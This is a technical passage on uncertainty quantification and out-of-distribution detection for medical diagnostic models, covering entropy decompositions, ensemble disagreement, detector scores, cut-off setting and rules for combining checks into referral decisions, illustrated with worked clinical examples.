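Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and researchers use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the difference between the two. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, so researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection.

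| Probability of disease from each member | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give 0.01, half give 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All give 0.99, on an unfamiliar input | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two patients have the same average probability, so a probability threshold treats them alike, but mutual information distinguishes them. In the first case, every member gives a probability near one half, and another test on the patient is likely to be more useful than more training records. In the second, the members give nearly certain but conflicting predictions, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The low expected entropy in the second case does not prove that aleatoric uncertainty is absent, a caution given in *JUCAL* (2026), which presents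 a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together.

The third patient passes every check. The average is far from 0.5, the total uncertainty is low and the members give similar predictions, although none of them was trained on a case like this one.

In a two-class model, predictive entropy depends only on the average probability, so a cut-off on it refers the same patients as a suitable cut-off on the averaged confidence. Only the mutual information adds anything to the averaged probability. With more classes, predictive entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives. If a model gives its first choice 60% and a single alternative 40%, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If two alternatives get 20% each, it is 0.95 nats.

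### Why members agree on an unfamiliar input

Ensemble members learn from the same records, usually with the same architecture and implicit prior, and ordinary training does not reward them for differing where data are absent. Blattmann and colleagues cite work showing that large, flexible networks often converge on very similar solutions, and that common networks interpolate roughly linearly between neighbouring data points. If risk rises with heart rate throughout the training data, every member may extend the rise to a heart rate absent from those data and give a probability of 0.99.

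Shared training data can also lead every member of an ensemble to make the same error. Suppose a certain shadow on a chest X-ray always meant bacterial pneumonia in the training records, but a new virus produces the same shadow. All members learned the same association, so they all predict bacterial pneumonia, and adding more members would not help. Even an exact Bayesian calculation can give bacterial pneumonia a high probability if none of the models it averages over allows for the new disease.

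Separate copies of a network may agree even more when the network is larger. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports of "epistemic collapse", in which the epistemic estimate shrinks as networks grow, even when training data remain scarce. One explanation it cites, from Andreas Kirsch, is that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so separate copies disagree less.

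### Whether mutual information is the right measure

The argument for mutual information is that it has a clear meaning. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much learning the correct weights would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds that it depends on each ensemble member's whole predicted distribution, so it detects disagreements that variance misses. This advantage matters mainly for numerical predictions, because a single probability fully describes a yes-or-no prediction.

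The critics object that mutual information does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. Among other faults, it is not highest under complete ignorance, according to a 2023 critique summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for a patient, the predictive entropy is 0.693 and the expected entropy is 0.5, so mutual information is only 0.193. It is 0.637 for the patient in the table for whom the members split between 0.01 and 0.99, even though only two values are plausible there.

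Another fault is that the same gap between members scores differently depending on where it lies. Two members at 45% and 55% give a mutual information of 0.005, while two at 1% and 11% give 0.026. A defender could answer both objections by saying that mutual information measures how much learning the true risk would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. If the true risk might be anything, learning it would often still leave the diagnosis in doubt. And for a clinic that clears patients below 1%, a disagreement between 1% and 11% matters more than one between 45% and 55%.

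Young objects to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. In a clinical version of his abstract example, all the training records come from adults, and each has a 50% chance of disease regardless of what the record shows. Among children, either all have the disease or none do, with even odds. For a child, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, and all of it is mutual information, because knowing which is true would remove it. Adult records contain no information about which is true, so adding more of them would not reduce the uncertainty, but a single child's diagnosis would remove it entirely.

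This uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the measure but not by the definition. Young considers the reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily more of the same. He thinks this reply concedes the point, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one could collect. For a hospital, more of the same would be more records from its present patients, while other data would be records from patients it has not yet included.

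Young also tested whether ensembles estimate mutual information correctly, using a noisier version in which the risk in the unseen group is either 10% or 90%. The correct mutual information is 0.368 nats. He trained ensembles of eight small networks, and their estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Every well-trained network learned to predict 50%, which is the best single prediction when 10% and 90% are equally likely. Proper posterior samples would have split between 10% and 90%. This result applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem. For an ensemble trained once on one dataset, Young's concern about starting weights applies instead.

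### Whether the two kinds can be separated in practice

Part of the difficulty is that when a small ensemble is very confident, the arithmetic assigns most of the remaining uncertainty to the aleatoric term. Suppose four of five members give a disease a probability of 0 and the fifth gives it 1%. The predictive entropy is 0.0144 and the expected entropy, which is the aleatoric term, is 0.0112. Mutual information therefore makes up only 22% of the total, even though the members' disagreement is the only reason for any doubt. Christensen and colleagues prove that, in a two-class model, no other five predictions with the same predictive entropy would give a larger share.

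Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average. If the posterior is split evenly between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the two members of a two-member ensemble give the same probability half the time, and the estimate is then 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.32, half the true value. Christensen and colleagues recommend considering these limits when interpreting the numbers. Adding members reduces both problems but takes more computing time.

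In their experiments on small photographs and handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell to about 20% of the total in the largest networks. They also held out some classes as unfamiliar inputs. The aleatoric term often detected these better than the epistemic term, although the epistemic term should be better at this.

Results on medical images were more favourable. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods for outlining lung nodules, throat tumours and parts of the eye. Several experts had outlined each image, so their disagreement was a direct measure of its ambiguity. In most comparisons, epistemic uncertainty was better for detecting unfamiliar images and aleatoric uncertainty for detecting ambiguous ones, as theory recommends. Ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty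 best. With the other methods, detection of unfamiliar images also depended on how the developers had modelled aleatoric uncertainty, which should not happen if the two kinds are separate.

Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, provide further evidence in favour. They trained chest X-ray models on between about 138 and 137,593 images and measured the standard deviation across 30 dropout passes. More training data lowered the standard deviation at every stage of training, as it should for an epistemic measure, and the standard deviation helped slightly in finding the models' errors. But it also rose late in training, when the models began to overfit, although the data had not changed. It therefore depended on the training process as well as the amount of data, which is consistent with Young's argument.

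Blattmann and colleagues compared three of the approximations (a variational network, an ensemble of 500 networks and an SNGP) on hospital-style records rather than images. They trained each to predict death from prostate cancer within 13 years of diagnosis, using data on 7,664 men with the disease, 536 of whom died of it in that time. The three performed almost identically on the usual measures, with an AUROC of about 0.86 and an expected calibration error of about 1%.

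Their epistemic estimates differed sharply. The researchers ranked patients by each model's estimate and checked how well the model predicted outcomes along the ranking. The SNGP's predictions got worse as the estimate rose, as they should, but those of the ensemble and the variational network got better. A hospital that used either of those two models to refer the patients with the highest epistemic uncertainty would have referred patients whose outcomes the model predicted relatively well.

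The researchers' explanation lies in how they measured spread. They used the variance of the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and in a simple approximation this variance is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

At a probability of 99% this is about 25 times as large as at 50%, so easy cases with extreme probabilities look the most uncertain. The researchers then built an artificial dataset in which the amount of data and the randomness of the outcomes varied independently. The SNGP's estimate followed the amount of data, while the other two estimates mainly followed the randomness.

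This is strong evidence against one way of interpreting an ensemble's disagreement, but weaker evidence against ensembles in general. Blattmann and colleagues argue that measures on the probability scale would be biased too, but they deliberately did not use mutual information. They tested one clinical task and a limited set of designs, and describe their results as not definitive.

### Training the estimate to follow errors

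Developers can train a model to be uncertain when it is wrong, instead of relying on the posterior to produce useful uncertainty. Xu and colleagues do this with a "confidence–uncertainty boundary". At a given confidence, predictive entropy is lowest when all the remaining probability goes to one alternative and highest when it is spread evenly across all of them. Their target entropy is the minimum for predictions above 90% confidence and the maximum for the rest. An extra term in the training objective pushes correct predictions towards high confidence and low entropy, and wrong ones towards low confidence and high entropy.

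This raised a variational network's accuracy from 95% to 97% on chest X-rays showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or neither. The share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 43% to 90%. Monte Carlo dropout reached 63%.

After training, the method's second step uses one temperature to sharpen confident predictions and another to soften the rest. On the same X-rays, this reduced the average distance from the target curve from 1.44% to 0.79% but raised the expected calibration error from 0.56% to 1.00%. A hospital that applies a cost-based threshold needs accurate probabilities, so the second step made the model slightly worse for that purpose. In a two-class model, the minimum and maximum entropy are the same, so every prediction already lies on the curve and the step has nothing to correct.

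Xu and colleagues use total entropy without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Their experiment on diabetic eye disease shows a possible drawback of training uncertainty to follow correctness. When they cut the training data to a quarter, the ordinary variational network's average entropy on correct predictions rose from 0.34 to 0.56. With the extra training term, it rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. They interpret the smaller rise as robustness, and the model with the extra term was also more accurate when trained on the reduced data (76% against 70%). But a Bayesian estimate is supposed to become more uncertain when data are scarce, and the extra term weakened that signal.

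## Theory: how a detector recognises an unfamiliar input

A probability threshold and a Bayesian estimate both work with the diagnoses the model was trained on. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, and flags the input if the score passes a cut-off.

### What counts as unfamiliar in medicine

Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, built a test collection for a model that grades brain tumours. The model had learned from one type of MRI scan, all of adults with glioma, and classified their tumours as glioblastoma or less aggressive. The collection contains five kinds of unfamiliar input.

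| Kind of unfamiliarity | Examples | Can one of the model's two answers be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Blurring from movement, ghost images, noise | Yes |
| New patient group | Children with glioblastoma | Yes |
| New way of scanning | MRI scans taken with other settings | Yes |
| Unseen diagnosis | Stroke, multiple sclerosis, healthy adults | No |
| Wrong organ | Abdomen, lower spine | No |

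A new device usually belongs with the milder changes. For a model that distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on brain MRI, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) treats scans from a different scanner as a shift within the familiar classes, brains with stroke damage as near-OOD and heart scans as far-OOD. CT scans of the same patients were harder to place because the correct diagnosis was still one of the model's classes. The researchers called them near-OOD because they expected the model to be unreliable on CT, so the label depends partly on expected performance.

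Tissue slides complicate detection further because one slide can contain familiar and unfamiliar tissue side by side, as Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*.

### The score a detector would ideally use

Let *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) be the probability density of input *x* among familiar cases, meaning how common inputs like it are, and *p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*) its density among unfamiliar ones. The best possible score is their ratio:

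$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that at any given rate of false flags, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs.

Developers can estimate *p*<sub>in</sub> from their training data, but they rarely know *p*<sub>out</sub>, which would have to cover diseases that do not exist yet. An input can be rare among familiar cases without being likely among unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single measurement that averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar cases, so a detector that measures only this rarity treats them alike. But a reading of 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones, while a reading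 of −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar cases as among unfamiliar ones.

### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's softmax confidence is low. It needs no extra training, but softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 10 and 8.

The energy score keeps that information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it from the raw scores *z<sub>k</sub>* as

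$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

with the temperature set to 1. Training tends to raise the score of the correct class, so familiar inputs should have low energy, and the detector flags high energy. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give an energy of −2.1, against −10.1 for raw scores of 10 and 8. The two measures are closely related:

$$\ln(\text{softmax confidence}) = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum score. These two terms partly cancel in the confidence, so confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs less well than energy does. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 1.00 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

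Both scores can fail badly on extreme inputs. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a very mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens because the network becomes a linear function far from the training data, so its raw scores change at constant rates and the gap between them keeps growing.

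Suppose the two raw scores are 0.5*t* and 0.3*t* at distance *t*. At *t* = 10 the confidence is 88%, and at *t* = 50 it is 99.995%. The energy falls from about −5 to −25, so by the energy score, the more distant input also appears more familiar. Neither temperature scaling nor a confidence threshold prevents this. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have fixed limits, but laboratory values have no such limits in software. A creatinine result entered in the wrong units can be 88 times too large.

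### Scores from the model's internal features

A network's last hidden layer condenses the input into a list of numbers called features, which the output layer uses to compute raw scores. The output layer uses only some of the information in the features. *CORE* (2026) points out that detectors based on the output therefore miss any unfamiliar input that produces confident raw scores, even if its features are otherwise unusual. Feature-based detectors compare all the features with those of the training data.

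Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a widely used version based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary in each direction. Developers compute the average features μ<sub>c</sub> of each class *c* in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. For a new input with features φ, the squared distance to the nearest class is

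$$D^2(x) = \min_c\, (\phi - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c)$$

Consider a pneumonia model with only two features. Patients with pneumonia average (1, 0) and patients without it average (−1, 0). In both groups the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.5, and the two features vary independently. If the groups are equally common and follow bell curves, the correct probability of pneumonia depends only on the first feature, φ<sub>1</sub>:

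$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\phi_1}}$$

The decision boundary is at φ<sub>1</sub> = 0. A patient arrives with features (4, 2). The first feature is 3 standard deviations from the pneumonia average and the second is 4, so the patient's distance from that average is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The distance to the other class's average is 6.4. About 95% of pneumonia patients lie within a distance of 2.45 of their average, so this patient is far from both classes. But the patient is deep on the pneumonia side of the boundary, so the model gives a 99.97% probability of pneumonia.

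| Patient | Features | Probability of pneumonia | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pneumonia | (1, 0) | 88% | 0 |
| Ambiguous but familiar | (0, 0) | 50% | 1 |
| Unlike either class | (4, 2) | 99.97% | 5 |
| New disease with the features of pneumonia | (1, 0) | 88% | 0 |

A probability threshold would refer the ambiguous patient but miss the one at (4, 2), and a distance cut-off of 2.45 would do the reverse, which is the basic reason to use both. Neither would catch the new disease, because the network gives it the same features as ordinary pneumonia.

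The bell-curve assumption often fails in real networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) ran a statistical test on the features of an image network and rejected the assumption for every class. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces part of the problem to the length (norm) of the feature vector, which varies in ways the bell curves do not predict and distorts the distance. Rescaling every vector to the same length improves detection.

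Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring the distance to actual training cases. They rescale the features to length 1, giving a list *u*, and sort the training cases by distance from the new input. The score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

If *k* is 3 and the nearest training cases lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.4. A larger *k* makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training case. Sun and colleagues set *k* to 50 for one set of photographs and 200 for another.

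However, this detector needs the features of the training patients wherever it runs, whereas a Mahalanobis detector needs only averages and a covariance matrix. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) note in *DIsoN* that privacy rules or the developer's commercial interests can prevent a hospital from receiving those features. In their alternative, the hospital and the developer jointly train a small classifier to tell the new scan from all the training scans, exchanging only the classifier's weights. If the classifier quickly learns to tell them apart, the scan is probably unfamiliar. This method requires a separate round of training for every patient.

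### Density and reconstruction

A detector can also learn what familiar inputs look like without using the diagnoses. Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild familiar images, then flag images that it rebuilds badly. Density models estimate *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) directly and flag inputs with a low value.

A well-known flaw of density models is that they can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39, so the model rated the house numbers as more probable. Other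 types of density model had the same flaw.

In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that familiar inputs need not lie where density is highest. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence has roughly 60 heads, and a run of 100 would suggest a different coin. They therefore proposed flagging inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

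Lotfi and colleagues estimate the density of a diagnostic network's features instead of pixels, so that the score reflects content more than texture. This may help, but density is still not the ideal ratio. When Li and colleagues made a density model fit a network's features less well, detection of unfamiliar photographs improved. They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from familiar images, and found that using its error on new images to detect unfamiliar ones could fail completely.

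### Can a diagnostic network recognise what it never learned?

Li and colleagues object to building detectors from a classifier, because neither its output scores nor its feature scores measure whether an input comes from a different population. Output scores measure the model's uncertainty about which known label to choose, and feature scores measure whether the features are unusual. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

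They also estimated how much of the problem a better score could fix by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, an advantage that real detectors lack. On the hardest set, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest network. No simple score based on those features could catch the remaining cases.

Showing a model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training helps only if the unfamiliar inputs it meets later resemble them. In one experiment with an extra "unfamiliar" class, training on cups and skyscrapers helped the network recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. A hospital could use this method to prepare a model for images of the wrong organ and common artefacts, but not for an unknown virus.

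The same researchers doubt that Bayesian uncertainty can replace a detector. They argue that as familiar data accumulate, the posterior narrows towards one set of weights and epistemic uncertainty approaches zero, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their test, detection got worse as the training data grew. The argument depends on familiar data eventually settling the weights. In Young's example of adults and children, the data never settle them, but the members of the ensembles he trained stopped disagreeing anyway, so the objection still applies in practice.

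### Setting the cut-off

Developers usually have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, so they set the cut-off using familiar ones. They score familiar cases held out from training and use the 95th percentile as the cut-off, which flags about 5% of familiar inputs.

The quantile rule from conformal prediction gives an exact version. With 199 held-out cases and a target false-flag rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 190th score, counting from the most familiar. If new familiar patients are exchangeable with the held-out ones, the expected false-flag rate is at most 5%. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) stresses that the rule limits only the false-flag rate and does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will be flagged.

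Like conformal coverage, the 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. With 199 cases, a hospital's actual rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate below a target with a stated probability, such as 95%.

Exchangeability can fail even when nobody changes the equipment. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) applies the same rule to measurements from a particle collider. It treats exchangeability as an assumption for data taken weeks apart and checks the false-alarm rate on later clean data. A hospital could run the same check on recent scans that staff have confirmed as ordinary.

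Published figures at "95%" are easy to misread because researchers define them in opposite ways. Sun and colleagues set their detector to pass 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Lotfi and colleagues set theirs to flag 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. It flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are right. In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs,

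$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-flag rate}}$$

Increasing the detection rate to 100% would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 17%. Cutting the false-flag rate to 1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise it to 48%. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, as might happen early in an epidemic, 67% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

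The base rate can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble that raised false alarms about nine times as often.

### An unfamiliar case is not always a wrong answer

A model may diagnose a scan from a new device correctly and still get an ordinary scan wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have unfamiliar scans, and that the model misdiagnoses about half of these patients and about 5% of the rest. It makes about 55 errors. A perfect detector refers the 10 patients with unfamiliar scans and prevents about 5 of those errors. About 50 errors remain, and the model would have diagnosed about 5 of the referred patients correctly.

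Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found this difference in fetal ultrasound. Their main model identified which part of the fetus an image showed, and its accuracy fell on images from other hospitals. They also trained models to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group, and used each model's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images. The scanner models were best at detecting images from other hospitals. But using their uncertainty to decide when the main model should abstain generally gave worse results than using the main model's own uncertainty.

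A likely reason is that a scanner model responds to texture and noise, which can change while the anatomy stays recognisable. Developers often train diagnostic networks to ignore such changes, and Li and colleagues note that this makes the networks' outputs a poor signal of mild shifts. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score to suit its purpose. A hospital that wants to know when to retrain its model should prioritise detecting unfamiliar data, while one that wants to refer doubtful patients should test how many errors remain after the model abstains.

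## Theory: how to combine the scores into one decision

A hospital that runs several checks on each case needs a rule for turning their scores into one decision. The simplest rule gives each check its own cut-off and refers the case if any check flags it. The alternative is to merge the scores into a single number with a single cut-off.

### The arithmetic of stacked gates

Call a case good if the model's answer is right and bad if it is wrong. Suppose each of three checks wrongly flags 5% of good cases and misses 20% of bad ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, a good case has a 0.95³, or 85.7%, chance of passing all three, so the checks refer 14.3% of good cases. A bad case has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of passing all three.

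Real checks may not be independent. The false-flag rate reaches its maximum of 15% if no good case triggers more than one check. If all three checks miss the same bad cases, 20% of bad cases still get through. If both happen among 900 good and 100 bad cases, the three checks refer 135 good cases and miss the same 20 bad ones as a single check. The worst-case false-flag rate is close to the rate for independent checks, but the worst-case miss rate is 25 times as high. The benefit of extra checks therefore depends mainly on whether they fail on the same cases.

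Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose half of each check's misses, or 10% of all bad cases, are cases that none of the checks can catch, such as patients with a new disease that gives the network the same features as pneumonia. Each check then misses one ninth of the other 90%. If those misses are independent, the cases missed by all three checks add only 0.9 × (1/9)³, or 0.1% of all bad cases. The combined checks therefore miss 10.1% of bad cases instead of 0.8%, and adding more checks that can't catch the shared cases would barely reduce that figure.

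Extra gates can also do harm when doctors have time for only a fixed number of referrals. Suppose the hospital can refer 5% of good cases in total. Three gates with independent false flags must then each flag only 1.7% of good cases, so each needs a stricter cut-off and misses more bad ones. If the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, a gate that missed 20% of bad cases when used alone now misses about 36%. All three gates together miss about 4.6% of bad cases if their misses are independent, but 36% if they all miss the same cases.

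A hospital could reduce false flags by referring a case only when more than one check flags it. If the checks are independent, the three possible rules compare as follows.

| Flags needed for a referral | Good cases referred | Bad cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Three | 0.01% | 48.8% |

Requiring two flags suits checks that all test for the same failure. It works badly for checks that test for different failures, because a patient with an unfamiliar disease and a confident prediction may trigger only the out-of-distribution detector.

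Combining gates with different functions did help in a test on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a model without checks was right on 80.5% of familiar recordings, and on 67.5% when the test also included unfamiliar ones. Adding an out-of-distribution detector raised the second figure to 80.7%, but the model then answered only 49.5% of cases. On familiar recordings, the detector withheld 1.5% of answers and accuracy hardly changed. A threshold on softmax confidence improved accuracy on familiar recordings but did not protect effectively against unfamiliar ones. Using both gates gave the highest accuracy in both settings. Part of that gain comes from answering fewer cases, since at the same cut-offs two gates always refer at least as many cases as either one alone.

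### Adding expected error to unfamiliarity

Gates don't account for how close a case came to failing the other checks. A case that narrowly passes every gate gets an answer, even though several mild warnings together may justify a referral.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the rule with the lowest expected cost when a model faces both routine errors and unfamiliar inputs. It uses two quantities. One is the expected error, which is 1 minus the highest true probability among the known diseases. The other is the density ratio described earlier, which measures how common such an input is among unfamiliar cases relative to familiar ones. If *c*<sub>in</sub> is the cost of referring a familiar case and *c*<sub>out</sub> the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, the model should abstain when

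$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1 - \max_k p_k\big) \;+\; c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{in}}$$

The factor 1 − *c*<sub>in</sub> − *c*<sub>out</sub> is the penalty for a wrong answer on a familiar case. Setting *c*<sub>out</sub> to zero gives Chow's rule. If *c*<sub>in</sub> and *c*<sub>out</sub> add up to 1, wrong answers on familiar cases carry no penalty and the rule becomes a pure out-of-distribution detector.

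Suppose that a referral has a loss of 0.1 and accepting an unfamiliar input has a loss of 0.2, which leaves 0.7 for a wrong answer. The limit for referral would be 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.143, using expected error alone, and 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5, using the density ratio alone. A patient with a confidence of 0.90, and so an expected error of 0.1, and a density ratio of 0.2 is below both limits. But the combined rule refers this patient because the weighted sum, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.11, is more than the referral loss of 0.1.

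| Confidence | Density ratio | Combined score | Separate limits | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.054 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.110 | Answer | Refer |
| 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.086 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.134 | Refer | Refer |

Tightening the gates does not reproduce this rule, because on a graph of expected error against density ratio, two gates accept a rectangle of cases and the best rule accepts a triangle. The hospital could refer the patient at 0.90 by lowering its limit on expected error to just under 0.10. But it would then also refer the patient at 0.88, whose prediction the combined rule accepts because the input is so clearly familiar.

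The weight on the density ratio, *c*<sub>out</sub>, also has to reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If accepting an unfamiliar patient is as harmful as misdiagnosing a familiar one, weights of 0.2 and 0.7 correspond to a clinic where 22% of patients are unfamiliar. If only 1% are, *c*<sub>out</sub> falls to about 0.007, and the patient at 0.90 scores 0.071 and gets an answer. A hospital that keeps its weights fixed will therefore refer too few patients at the start of an epidemic or too many in ordinary times.

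When the harms are equal, the rule amounts to comparing the penalty for a referral with the total chance of a wrong answer, including the chance that the patient has a disease the model was not trained to recognise. It differs from Chow's rule only in assigning no penalty to referring an unfamiliar patient.

The formula has no separate term for Bayesian uncertainty. Averaging over plausible models can still improve the estimate of expected error, and their disagreement can roughly stand in for the density ratio. But a third gate on predictive entropy would largely repeat the probability threshold.

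### Why confidence alone can refer the wrong patients

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for unknown diseases, high confidence can be a sign of danger, although confidence thresholds normally refer cases with low confidence. They consider a model that has learned all but one of the possible classes perfectly and a designer whose only aim is to catch the missing one. The best rule then refers a case when the model's confidence is *above* a limit that varies from case to case.

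The model divides all its probability among the diseases it was trained to recognize. Two patients might each have a 45% chance of pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | New disease | Model's confidence in pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.45 / 0.90 = 50% |
| Patient B | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.45 / 0.50 = 90% |

With a threshold of 80%, the system refers patient A and accepts patient B, who is five times as likely to have the new disease. It would accept both at 40% and refer both at 95%, so no threshold makes it refer only patient B.

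In an artificial example, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model on three of four groups of points, and it was much more confident about the omitted group than about the three it had seen. A threshold on the highest raw score failed in the same way. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how often hospitals meet them. Hospitals also can't apply the reversed rule directly, because the limit for each patient depends on the true probabilities.

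### What a hospital would have to estimate

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a similar rule from a different goal. A hospital sets the minimum share of familiar cases that the model must answer, *t*, and a weight between 0 and 1, α, for the harm of accepting unfamiliar ones. The best score is then

$$\text{expected loss} + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1-\alpha} \times \text{density ratio}$$

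With *t* = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the density ratio gets a weight of 0.9. This version does not require the hospital to know what share of its patients are unfamiliar. The expected loss can also penalize some mistakes more than others, such as a missed disease more than a false alarm.

They also prove that, without assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like, no method that learns only from familiar cases can guarantee a nearly optimal rule. Suppose that a blood measurement averages 0 in familiar patients. The hospital should refer patients with high readings if a new disease raises the measurement to 2, but patients with low readings if the disease lowers it to −2. The training data are the same in both situations, so a method that learns only from them cannot determine which patients to refer. Separate gates face this limit too, because they still need a cut-off for unfamiliarity.

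One way around it is to use unlabelled records from the model's actual use, which contain a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Developers train a second classifier to distinguish these records from the training data, and from its output they estimate how much more common a given kind of input is in use than in training. If that figure is *m* and a share π of the records are unfamiliar, the density ratio is

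$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{m - (1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

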